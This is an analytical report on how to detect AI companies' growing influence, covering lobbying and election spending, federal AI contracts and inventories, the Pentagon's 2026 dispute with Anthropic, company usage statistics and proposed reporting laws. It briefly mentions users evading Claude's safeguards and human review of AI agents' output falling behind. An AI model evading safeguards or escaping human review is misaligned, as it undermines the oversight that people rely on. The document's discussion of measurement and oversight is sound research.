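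Evidence of steering would have to show which way behaviour changed and who decided on the change. If shoppers who use one assistant all began to favour the same retailer, the cause might be the retailer's low prices or a quirk of the model. Steering would be more plausible if the shift began when the developer signed a contract with the retailer, and users of other assistants didn't make the same shift. Even then, confirming it would require examining the contract or the instructions given to the model, neither of which appears in sales statistics.

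## What would show AI companies or AI systems gaining sway over governments?

Contracts between companies are usually private, but governments publish many of theirs, and US law makes companies report what they spend on lobbying and elections. These records help show whether AI companies are swaying officials through money, contracts and expertise. Officials can also rely on AI systems' judgement instead of their own, and the main public evidence of that is a yearly inventory of federal agencies' AI uses. AI companies' political spending rose quickly in 2026, but the November elections showed how hard it is to infer influence from spending.

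### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more individually. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

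The growth in lobbying spending comes mainly from the newer companies. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Google's and Microsoft's stayed at about $6.5 million and $5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI's share of the four companies' total rose from roughly a sixth to a third. That could mean their influence is growing, or just that they were opening the Washington offices their competitors already had.

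Companies report these sums every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Each report gives a single total for all topics, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the $5.9 million concerned AI. The law also doesn't count someone as a lobbyist for a client if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for that client. An AI researcher who explains a new model to a senator's staff twice a year may not appear in any report, even if the explanation changes a bill.

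Such advice matters more when a government has few experts of its own. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and spring 2026.

An industry total also adds together companies that want different things. The Project On Government Oversight notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. If one company spends $3 million supporting a rule and another spends $3 million opposing it, the total is $6 million, though their efforts may cancel out.

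### The 2026 midterms as a test

Most of the recorded election money went through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker and puts the spending at $72.3 million. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry's political influence.

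Contributions were much greater. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Some of the roughly $100 million gap is unspent money, including just over $20 million held by Leading the Future, the largest network opposed to strict regulation. Some may have gone to staff or to advertising that doesn't name a candidate.

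Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a nonprofit passes on a company's money, the report may name only the nonprofit. The amount spent can also be uncertain. For South Carolina's Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network in official records and $4.8 million in press reports.

That money supported a Republican who lost. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published in Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly while pro-safety groups won big. Hashim counts South Carolina as the only competitive general-election race that Leading the Future entered, whereas Gage counts three, all of which the group lost.

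The pro-safety and populist groups that did well had also spent more, so the results don't show that money had no effect. AI companies as a whole didn't lose, either. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the main pro-safety network, so a good result for Public First may have increased Anthropic's influence.

Party explains the results better than money does. Gage names nine general-election candidates whom Public First supported. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Two groups that campaigned against AI-industry influence targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost, but ten of those were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how these candidates would have done without it.

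A high win rate can also be misleading. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing candidates who were already likely to win makes a group look powerful whether or not it affected the results, as in Dahl's chameleon problem.

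Winning a race may not bring the desired policy either. In a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Industry money can hurt the candidate it supports. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found Democratic advertising about the industry in 136 federal and governors' races. One advertisement attacked a North Carolina candidate for being backed by an AI super PAC. But money can also influence legislators without being spent. A legislator who fears a $5 million campaign may drop a bill, and no spending report would record the threat. White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage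 to such fear, and Hashim expects Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after November.

How legislators vote would therefore be a better indicator than who wins elections. A researcher could compare legislators who received AI money with those who didn't, matching them by party, type of district and past votes. If the recipients then voted more often to override state AI laws, that would be evidence of influence, though donors might still have picked legislators who already leaned that way.

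### Government contracts

Government contracts give a company income and sometimes make the government depend on that company. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for federal contracts whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, but their potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

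The larger figure is a ceiling that the government may never reach, and it is about thirteen times what the government had committed. The keyword search also misses AI software bought under descriptions such as "enterprise platform", and it counts contracts in which AI is a minor part. Large vendors hold most of the contract value, though 87% of firms have only one or two contracts.

Here too, a high share can come from a small total. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that the data-analysis company Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money awarded in fiscal 2025 under one fast method of buying commercial technology. That share was worth $27 million, so the total was about $68 million. A single award accounted for $19.6 million of Palantir's share.

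Contract values can also understate dependence. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that federal agencies could buy Anthropic's Claude for $1 per user until the end of October 2026. At that price, an agency could give Claude to 100,000 employees for $100,000, less than many consultancy contracts cost.

Government contract records usually name only the company that signs the contract. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence, contained Claude, but a list of contractors would show Palantir. Live in the Future's *The Pentagon Gave Two Companies $21 Billion in AI Contracts* argues that nobody in procurement measures shared dependence on a few model developers. Cen and colleagues' ranking of who supplies whom, which places federal agencies near the bottom, shows only part of this dependence.

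### What the inventories count

The AI in Government Act of 2020 and White House guidance require US agencies to publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% over 2024, while Brookings gives 69%. GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings's figure implies about 2,130. The 2024 totals probably differ because agencies added to that year's list after its first release.

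Some entries name the software, which gives a rough idea of who supplies it. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries and Claude in 25. But an entry counts once whether an office uses the tool for ten letters or a million benefit claims. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* says more about the scale of use because it estimates the number of licences for common uses.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report to the inventory, so it omits the department with nearly 99% of the potential value of AI contracts. The two sources therefore can't be combined to show what the money bought. Other agencies may leave out national-security uses, and FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* quotes the Justice Department's statement that its list is incomplete.

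The 445 "high-impact" uses are the entries most relevant to the handover of judgement to AI. The Biden administration asked agencies to identify AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their special status, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies most often explained that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

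Some of the downgraded systems help FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. Agents still make every decision about the threats ranked highest, but they may never look at those the AI ranks lowest. The narrower definition can therefore exclude the agenda control that RAND describes.

Agencies must also explain how they test high-impact systems and how people can appeal, but the entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lack some of the required information. Even complete entries wouldn't show how often officials depart from the AI's advice. If officials reverse 1% of its recommendations, the AI may be very accurate, or they may be approving its recommendations without much scrutiny. An agency could find out which by having officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the advice, then comparing their decisions with those in similar cases where they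 saw it.

### AI-written documents and complicated laws

The use of AI in official writing is another possible sign. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or edited about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints to a US financial regulator and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

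The complaints show that AI can affect what a government receives as well as what it writes. A person who struggles with formal English may use AI to get a fair hearing. A lobbying group could use the same tool to send a regulator 10,000 differently worded comments on a proposed rule. Officials can easily recognise 10,000 copies of one letter, but a detector wouldn't reveal that these comments came from one source, just as it wouldn't reveal that AI-written websites share an owner.

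Legislative speeches suit the excess-word method from biomedical research because parliaments keep dated transcripts going back decades. But politicians have long read speeches their staff wrote, and, as with AI-drafted opinion pieces, the developer gains influence only if the model changes the argument. Comparing an aide's instructions with the model's draft and the final speech would show whether the model added arguments or policy details that nobody asked for, and whether the politician delivered them.

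The complexity of legislation, which Kulveit and colleagues propose as a sign that people can no longer follow the law, was rising long before ChatGPT. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of US and German federal legislation and the cross-references within it from 1994 to 2018. Both countries' laws grew much larger and more complex, mainly because the welfare state expanded, supported by an expanding tax system.

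AI could also make laws shorter by finding duplicate provisions, or make a long law easier for a legislator to understand. Researchers could measure the concern more directly by asking legislators' staff what a bill does, with and without an AI assistant, and repeating the test every few years. If scores without the assistant fell for bills of similar length, people would be losing their ability to understand the law without AI.

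### Ordinary supplier or source of leverage?

Governments have long relied on companies for things they can't make themselves, including fighter jets and payroll software. Much of this buying involves little competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) found 7,294 companies that received at least 90% of their unclassified money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competing for it. They took in $97 billion in fiscal 2025, most of it presumably unrelated to AI. One view is that an AI developer is just another supplier, and a government that dislikes its terms can go elsewhere.

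Stead and Hobbs argue, to the contrary, that whoever controls the AI that governments and critical systems depend on could dictate terms and resist regulation, especially once alternatives disappear. An AI model can also affect many kinds of work at once, unlike a payroll system, and its developer can limit what it will do.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a rare chance to compare the two views. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and then set out to remove Claude from its systems.

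| Evidence | Points to ordinary procurement | Points to leverage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching time | Shorter than the buyer can manage without the product | Longer than that | About seven months |
| Fallback capacity | Other suppliers or staff can do the work | Nobody else can, or all set the same terms | OpenAI and Google replaced Claude |
| Terms after the dispute | The buyer gets what it could get elsewhere | The buyer accepts terms it had rejected | The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits |

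Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by June. The Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites BBC coverage. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

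On balance, this looks more like ordinary procurement. Anthropic could withhold its product for certain uses but couldn't stop the Pentagon from seeking another supplier with fewer restrictions. The Pentagon also put considerable pressure on Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts disagreed about how far that pressure could go. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this ruling still let the Pentagon choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*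 (Defense News, 2026). That is a concern about the supplier's leverage over the government, even though the supplier lost the case.

The result might not apply to other governments or later years. The Pentagon is an exceptionally large customer, and in 2026 several developers had models good enough to replace Claude. A small country's tax office might have neither advantage. Its position would be weaker still if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work, or if every available supplier set the same limits.

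Leverage may also work without any open dispute. If officials know that replacing a supplier would take seven months, they may avoid a rule that would anger the company, and no contract or court record would show that they had considered the rule. A government could measure its dependence in advance by switching an important system to its backup for a day each year and recording how long the change took and which tasks failed.

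## What do AI companies' own usage reports show?

Statistical offices have to survey businesses to learn whether they use AI, but AI companies have records of the requests their own systems handle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published summaries of such records. The summaries show people using AI for a growing range of tasks, and give conflicting evidence on whether countries that use it little are catching up. They provide little evidence about which companies people depend on, because each covers only one company's customers.

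### How Anthropic builds its index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and downloadable data on how people use Claude. For its report on February 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and another million from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products.

Claude then matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do. A request to fix a faulty program, for example, might match "modify existing software", which O*NET lists under software developers. Anthropic (2026) also has Claude answer set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether it concerns work, coursework or private life, how much freedom the user gave the AI, and whether Claude succeeded.

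Anthropic publishes only totals. It compared its analysis tool, then called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched.

### More varied tasks, less equal countries

The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Part of this fall came from programmers moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic appears in the API data. There, the share of the ten most common tasks rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. The 33% figure may understate how much of the API traffic is programming, because Claude Code splits a job into many small requests that Claude labels as different tasks.

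The time of year also affects usage. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between the two samples, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Each sample covered only a week, so a short-lived change in usage could skew it. Anthropic later found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

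Differences in use between countries grew. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45%. Within the United States, the ten leading states' share fell from 40% to 38%. Anthropic estimated that states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from an earlier estimate of two to five.

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the weekly samples with continuous sampling. This should make the data less sensitive to holidays and deadlines, but it makes comparison with older figures harder. The main text of the June report has no new figure for the top ten tasks or the top 20 countries. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard for the index still listed 26 June as its last update. Anthropic has since published studies of single topics, including one in November of 207,049 sessions related to research. Data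 analysis made up about a third of those sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

The June report has better evidence on how much people let Claude decide. Claude rated how much it could decide for itself in each conversation, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (an extreme amount). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than other Claude conversations, and about two-thirds of the gap was because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. Among conversations that produced a blog post, the median had a single human prompt in Claude Code and 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's other products.

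Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Stanford researchers found that over half of conversations involved handing Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, though, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. This suggests that most users still made the main choices, at least within the conversation, but it doesn't show whether Claude's advice changed those choices.

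### The IMF's concentration index

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's data to calculate an "AI concentration index" for more than 100 countries. The index measures how far the time AI saves is tilted towards a country's better-paid occupations. Despite its name, it doesn't measure concentration among AI companies.

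Fan and Nguyen multiply the number of Claude.ai conversations on each task by the hours that Claude estimates it saves per conversation. They add up the results for nine occupational groups, rank the groups by pay, and calculate:

index = (2 / μ) × Σ [g × (R − ½) × e]

For each group, g is its share of all the time saved, e is its share of employment, and R is the position of its middle worker in the pay ranking, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all groups, and μ is the sum of g × e. The index is positive if the savings tilt towards well-paid occupations and negative if they tilt towards poorly paid ones. If a single group has all the savings, the formula reduces to 2R − 1. For the best-paid 5% of workers, for example, R would be 0.975 and the index 0.95.

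In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. It was positive in nearly every country. But it fell in 53 of 110 countries between November and February, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Fan and Nguyen conclude that AI's benefits go mostly to a small group of professionals in poor countries and are more widely shared in rich ones.

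Some of this contrast would appear even if professionals were the only AI users in every country. The index would be 0.70 if the best-paid 30% of workers had all the savings, and 0.95 if the best-paid 5% did. Professionals make up a larger share of workers in rich countries, so the same pattern of use gives those countries a lower index.

Anthropic's privacy rules probably exaggerate the contrast further. Anthropic publishes a task for a country only if enough of that country's conversations match it. Mainly for this reason, 29% of the conversations in the country data have no task listed, compared with 3% in the worldwide data. The rule removes the rarer tasks, but Fan and Nguyen assume that the missing conversations resemble the rest. In a country with 300 conversations, the published data might show only programming, even if a third of the conversations dealt with farming, nursing and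 shop work. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen followed through all three periods, every usable conversation fell into one occupational group.

The index also describes tasks rather than the people who bring them. O*NET lists "assist students with coursework" as a teaching task, so the index may count a pupil who gets help with homework as a teacher who saved two and a half hours. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that a falling index may partly reflect changes in Claude's customers rather than wider spread of AI.

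The paper's formula also counts group size twice. The usual concentration index multiplies a group's average per person by the size of the group, but the paper multiplies g, which is already the group's total, by e. The paper's US figures give 0.49 with the published formula and 0.44 with the usual one. The error makes no difference where one group has all the savings, and it is too small to explain the gap between the United States and Tanzania.

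### What OpenAI and Microsoft count

OpenAI publishes its usage data as Signals, which it says should complement official statistics. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers a sample of ChatGPT messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on the free and paid plans that individuals usually manage for themselves. OpenAI added figures by country in August, and in October it released data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026).

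Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI finds that AI use is becoming more equal across countries. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use per person grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026. But its main chart shows changes in countries' ranks. One country can rise in rank only if another falls, so ranks can't show whether gaps in use are closing. Both companies could still be right, because their figures cover different customers and different months.

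The share of ChatGPT use that is for work is similarly hard to interpret. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests in OpenAI's consumer data. People may have started using ChatGPT more in their private lives. They may also have moved their work to products that the data exclude, such as business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Within OpenAI, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use.

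Suppose someone sends ChatGPT 50 messages about work and 50 about other things each week, then moves 30 of the work messages to Codex. Work drops from 50% of this person's ChatGPT messages to 29% (20 out of 70), although they use AI for work as much as before.

Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) classified conversations with Bing Copilot, its search chatbot, and recorded the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If someone asks how to fill in a tax form, the goal is to complete the form and the action is to explain it. This distinction would help with the homework problem in the IMF index, because the pupil's learning would be recorded separately from the AI's teaching.

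| Source | What it counts | How often | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude conversations and direct API traffic, by task and purpose, with countries for Claude.ai | Five samples from January 2025 to February 2026, then continuous sampling | Downloadable totals |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages from individual plans, by topic, activity, country and age | Monthly and quarterly figures, with updates in August and October 2026 | Downloadable totals |
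| *Working with AI* | Bing Copilot conversations, by work activity | One study, in 2025 | Published method and results |

Outsiders can recalculate shares and trends from the downloadable data. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone adapt OpenAI's data if they credit the source. But outsiders can't test whether a model categorized the conversations correctly without seeing the conversations.

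### Equal use with a single supplier

Suppose five regions send 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a country's AI requests. In every region, company A handles 90% of requests and company B handles the rest. Some years later, each region sends 20%, and A still handles 90% of requests in every region.

The HHI for regions falls from 3,250 to 2,000, and the effective number of regions rises from 3.1 to 5, because use is now equal across regions. The HHI for companies is 8,200 in both years, which is an effective number of 1.2. A's usage report would show only the regional figures, which would be the same if A handled 10% of the requests instead of 90%.

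Using Claude for a wider range of tasks can even make customers more dependent on Anthropic. A law firm that uses Claude only to check contracts could replace it fairly easily. If the firm also starts using Claude for legal research, billing and recruitment, this helps lower the ten most common tasks' share of usage, but the firm will find it harder to leave Anthropic.

An analyst needs each company's total use in the same unit to calculate the companies' shares. Anthropic's index counts conversations, while OpenAI's Signals counts messages. The typical blog post takes one conversation in either chat or Claude Code, but it takes about 13 user messages in chat and one in Claude Code. Anthropic's samples were also fixed at a million conversations, so their size would not have changed if Claude's traffic had doubled.

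Fan and Nguyen wanted to put a dollar value on the time that all AI systems save, but Anthropic doesn't publish its number of users. They started from an outside estimate of 18.9 million a month and assumed that half of these people use Claude on a given day and have three conversations each, which gives about 200 million conversations a week. They also assumed that Claude has 25% of professional AI conversations, which brings the total across all companies to 800 million a week. They estimated that the time saved is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP in the 86 countries covered.

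Claude's share of consumer web traffic is 3 to 4%, which Fan and Nguyen consider too low to represent its share of professional use. A share of 3.5% would make the $2.7 trillion estimate about seven times as large, whereas their own alternative assumptions give values from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The provider's market share is the figure that matters most for detecting concentrated influence, and here it had to come from outside the usage data.

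### What is missing, and the companies' reasons

Business use is the largest gap in these reports. OpenAI warns that its data on individual users probably underrepresent business and technical use, and it publishes separate Enterprise Signals for organisations. Anthropic's API data cover only direct traffic, so they leave out access to Claude sold through other companies' clouds, a substantial part of Anthropic's business. The published totals also don't identify the software companies that resell Claude inside their own products, or show how many customers rely on those products.

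The developers describe their own use of AI in separate studies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Internal use may increase a developer's power more than the same amount of customer use, because it can help the developer build its next model sooner.

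The companies also choose the categories, which can change how a result looks. Anthropic counts a conversation as "automation" if the user gives an instruction with little further input or keeps asking for corrections, as when someone has Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. Another analyst might count the second case as collaboration, which would lower the measured rate of automation without any change in behaviour.

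The companies say they publish only totals mainly to protect privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and their employers' plans, and a category with only a few conversations might identify someone. Anthropic therefore doesn't let outside researchers read conversations. In its 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions, and the researchers received only categories and percentages.

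This protected users but made errors hard to find. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the originals to check. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic's staff can refine a question over several weeks, but outside groups would have needed a new privacy review for each revision.

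Anthropic kept the right to review the studies for privacy, accuracy, confidential company information and anything that could help people misuse Claude. It altered or removed categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic said the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so it had not yet decided how far to expand it.

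These are good reasons to keep conversations private and to withhold very small categories. They don't explain why a company can't publish its total number of conversations or tokens each month, since a total covering millions of people identifies none of them. Commercial secrecy is a more likely reason, because competitors and investors could use that total to work out how fast the company is growing.

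## What should AI companies have to report about use?

AI companies can stop publishing usage data whenever they like, and Goldschlag warns that a business may decide public statistics are no longer worth producing. Legislators and researchers have proposed more dependable reporting, some of it compulsory, but mostly to track AI's effect on jobs. To help detect concentrated influence, the reports would need to show each AI provider's share of use in a given industry, show when an institution depends on a single model, and include the developers' own use of AI, but none of the main proposals would do all three.

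### Proposals in the United States

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require quarterly reports on AI and jobs. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Warner and Senator Ted Budd in April, would create a voluntary scheme for sharing data on AI use.

Neither bill has left committee. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists the compulsory bill at that stage, and the Office of Rep. Horsford (2026) has published a House version. The voluntary bill has one cosponsor and no House version, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. If the current Congress doesn't pass the Senate bills before it ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

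The Labor Department has arranged to get AI jobs data from technology companies without a new law. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that the department has signed memorandums of understanding with them. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling, who disclosed the agreements in August 2026, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data.

Three other proposals come from outside government. Goldschlag, writing for the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, recommends more data-sharing between AI developers and statistical agencies, and a standard method for producing usage data. Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index that would count tokens by industry and region, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants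 developers to report confidentially on how far they have automated their own research.

| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom and how often | Compulsory? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Warner bill | Listed companies and federal agencies, with some private companies to follow | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Labor Department, quarterly | Yes | Yes, with the underlying data |
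| Warner–Budd bill | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | How use divides among tasks, places and age groups | Labor Department, no fixed schedule | No | Yes, without attributing data to companies |
| Labor Department agreements | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others | How businesses use AI and expect to adopt it | Labor Department, no announced schedule | No | Findings promised |
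| Goldschlag | Large AI developers | Business customers, and use by task | Statistical agencies, no fixed schedule | No | As statistics |
| Brookings | Major AI providers | Tokens by industry and region | Federal agencies, close to real time | No | As totals |
| ARI | A handful of the largest developers | Automated AI research and human review of it | Federal regulator, quarterly and after major changes | Yes | Mostly as an annual summary |

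An earlier plan for compulsory reporting never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes a rule that would have required companies with the most powerful models and computing clusters to report on development, cybersecurity and safety tests. The rule relied on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the rule final. The government would have learned from the reports who was building the largest systems, but little about who depended on them.

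A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). New York's AI Labor Information Act would make private employers report how AI affects their workers and business practices. In August 2026, its supporters were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

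### What the job reports would miss

The Hawley–Warner bill would require companies to report layoffs "substantially due" to AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. For example, a company might dismiss 100 clerks because sales have fallen, then find that AI can do their work and decide not to replace them when sales recover. It could plausibly report that AI caused 100 layoffs or none. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report.

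Even accurate reports wouldn't show who had gained influence. A bank that replaced 1,000 employees with a single developer's agents would report the same figures as one that spread the work among ten suppliers. The reports could still be useful evidence of which industries are handing over tasks to AI fastest, because the bill requires industry codes.

Surveys could provide some of the missing data more cheaply, especially if they asked employers to name their main AI supplier. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market* describes a 2026 letter in which Warner, Hawley and other senators asked for AI questions in existing surveys of households, job openings and young people. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators were still pressing for better data in July.

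### Shares without totals

The Warner–Budd bill covers AI use directly, but the data it lists are percentages. A company would report what percentage of its users' requests are for tasks such as writing and coding, and how this varies by place and age. Suppose company A handles 900 million requests, 60% of them for coding, and company B handles 100 million, 20% for coding. Coding then makes up 56% of their combined requests. Without the totals, the Labor Department could only average the two percentages, which gives 40%.

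If A then left the scheme, the published figure would drop to 20% even though nobody had changed how they used AI. The department couldn't attribute any published data to a particular company, so outsiders might struggle to tell what had happened. They also couldn't calculate any provider's market share from the database.

The bill excludes information that a company has agreed by contract to keep confidential, which could remove much of the business use that matters most here. It also excludes AI systems intended mainly for a company's own use. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as endorsers of the bill. Their support makes them more likely to take part, but it also suggests that the bill requires little they would mind sharing.

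Brookings' index comes closer to what is needed because providers would report how many tokens they process. But it would publish industry totals that combine all providers, which can't show concentration. Suppose three developers each have a third of national AI use, so the national HHI is 3,333. If hospitals, banks and schools use equal amounts of AI, and each developer has 90% of a different sector and 5% of each of the others, the HHI within every sector is 8,150. A regulator would need each provider's figures for each sector to detect this higher concentration.

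The index would convert different kinds of use into "normalized token equivalents". The conversion rate could decide which company looks larger. If company A processes 100 million tokens of text and company B generates 50,000 images, B has a third of the total when an image counts as 1,000 tokens, and two-thirds when it counts as 4,000. Providers should therefore report the original counts as well.

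Sorting customers by industry is harder still. Goldschlag thinks AI developers probably lack the information to do it, partly because official industry codes describe individual workplaces, while developers often know only the company that pays. A statistical agency could instead match customer lists to its own business records, as the Census Bureau already does with companies that hold patents. If every developer supplied a list, the agency could also see which hospitals bought AI from only one developer.

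Matching would still miss indirect purchases. Suppose a software company puts one developer's model into a patient-records system and sells the system to 600 hospitals. The developer's customer list would show one software company and none of the hospitals.

### Internal use

Only ARI's plan would have developers regularly measure their own use of AI. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each quarter, they would report the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of several broad research categories. They would have four business days to report any material change in automation between quarterly reports.

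They would also report how much of the AI's work people check. If agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a week and people check 200, the review rate is 20%. If output rises to 10,000 and people check 500, the rate falls to 5%, even though people are checking more than twice as much work. People could still check carelessly when the rate is high, so ARI adds a test of whether reviewers have the time, information and authority to change the result.

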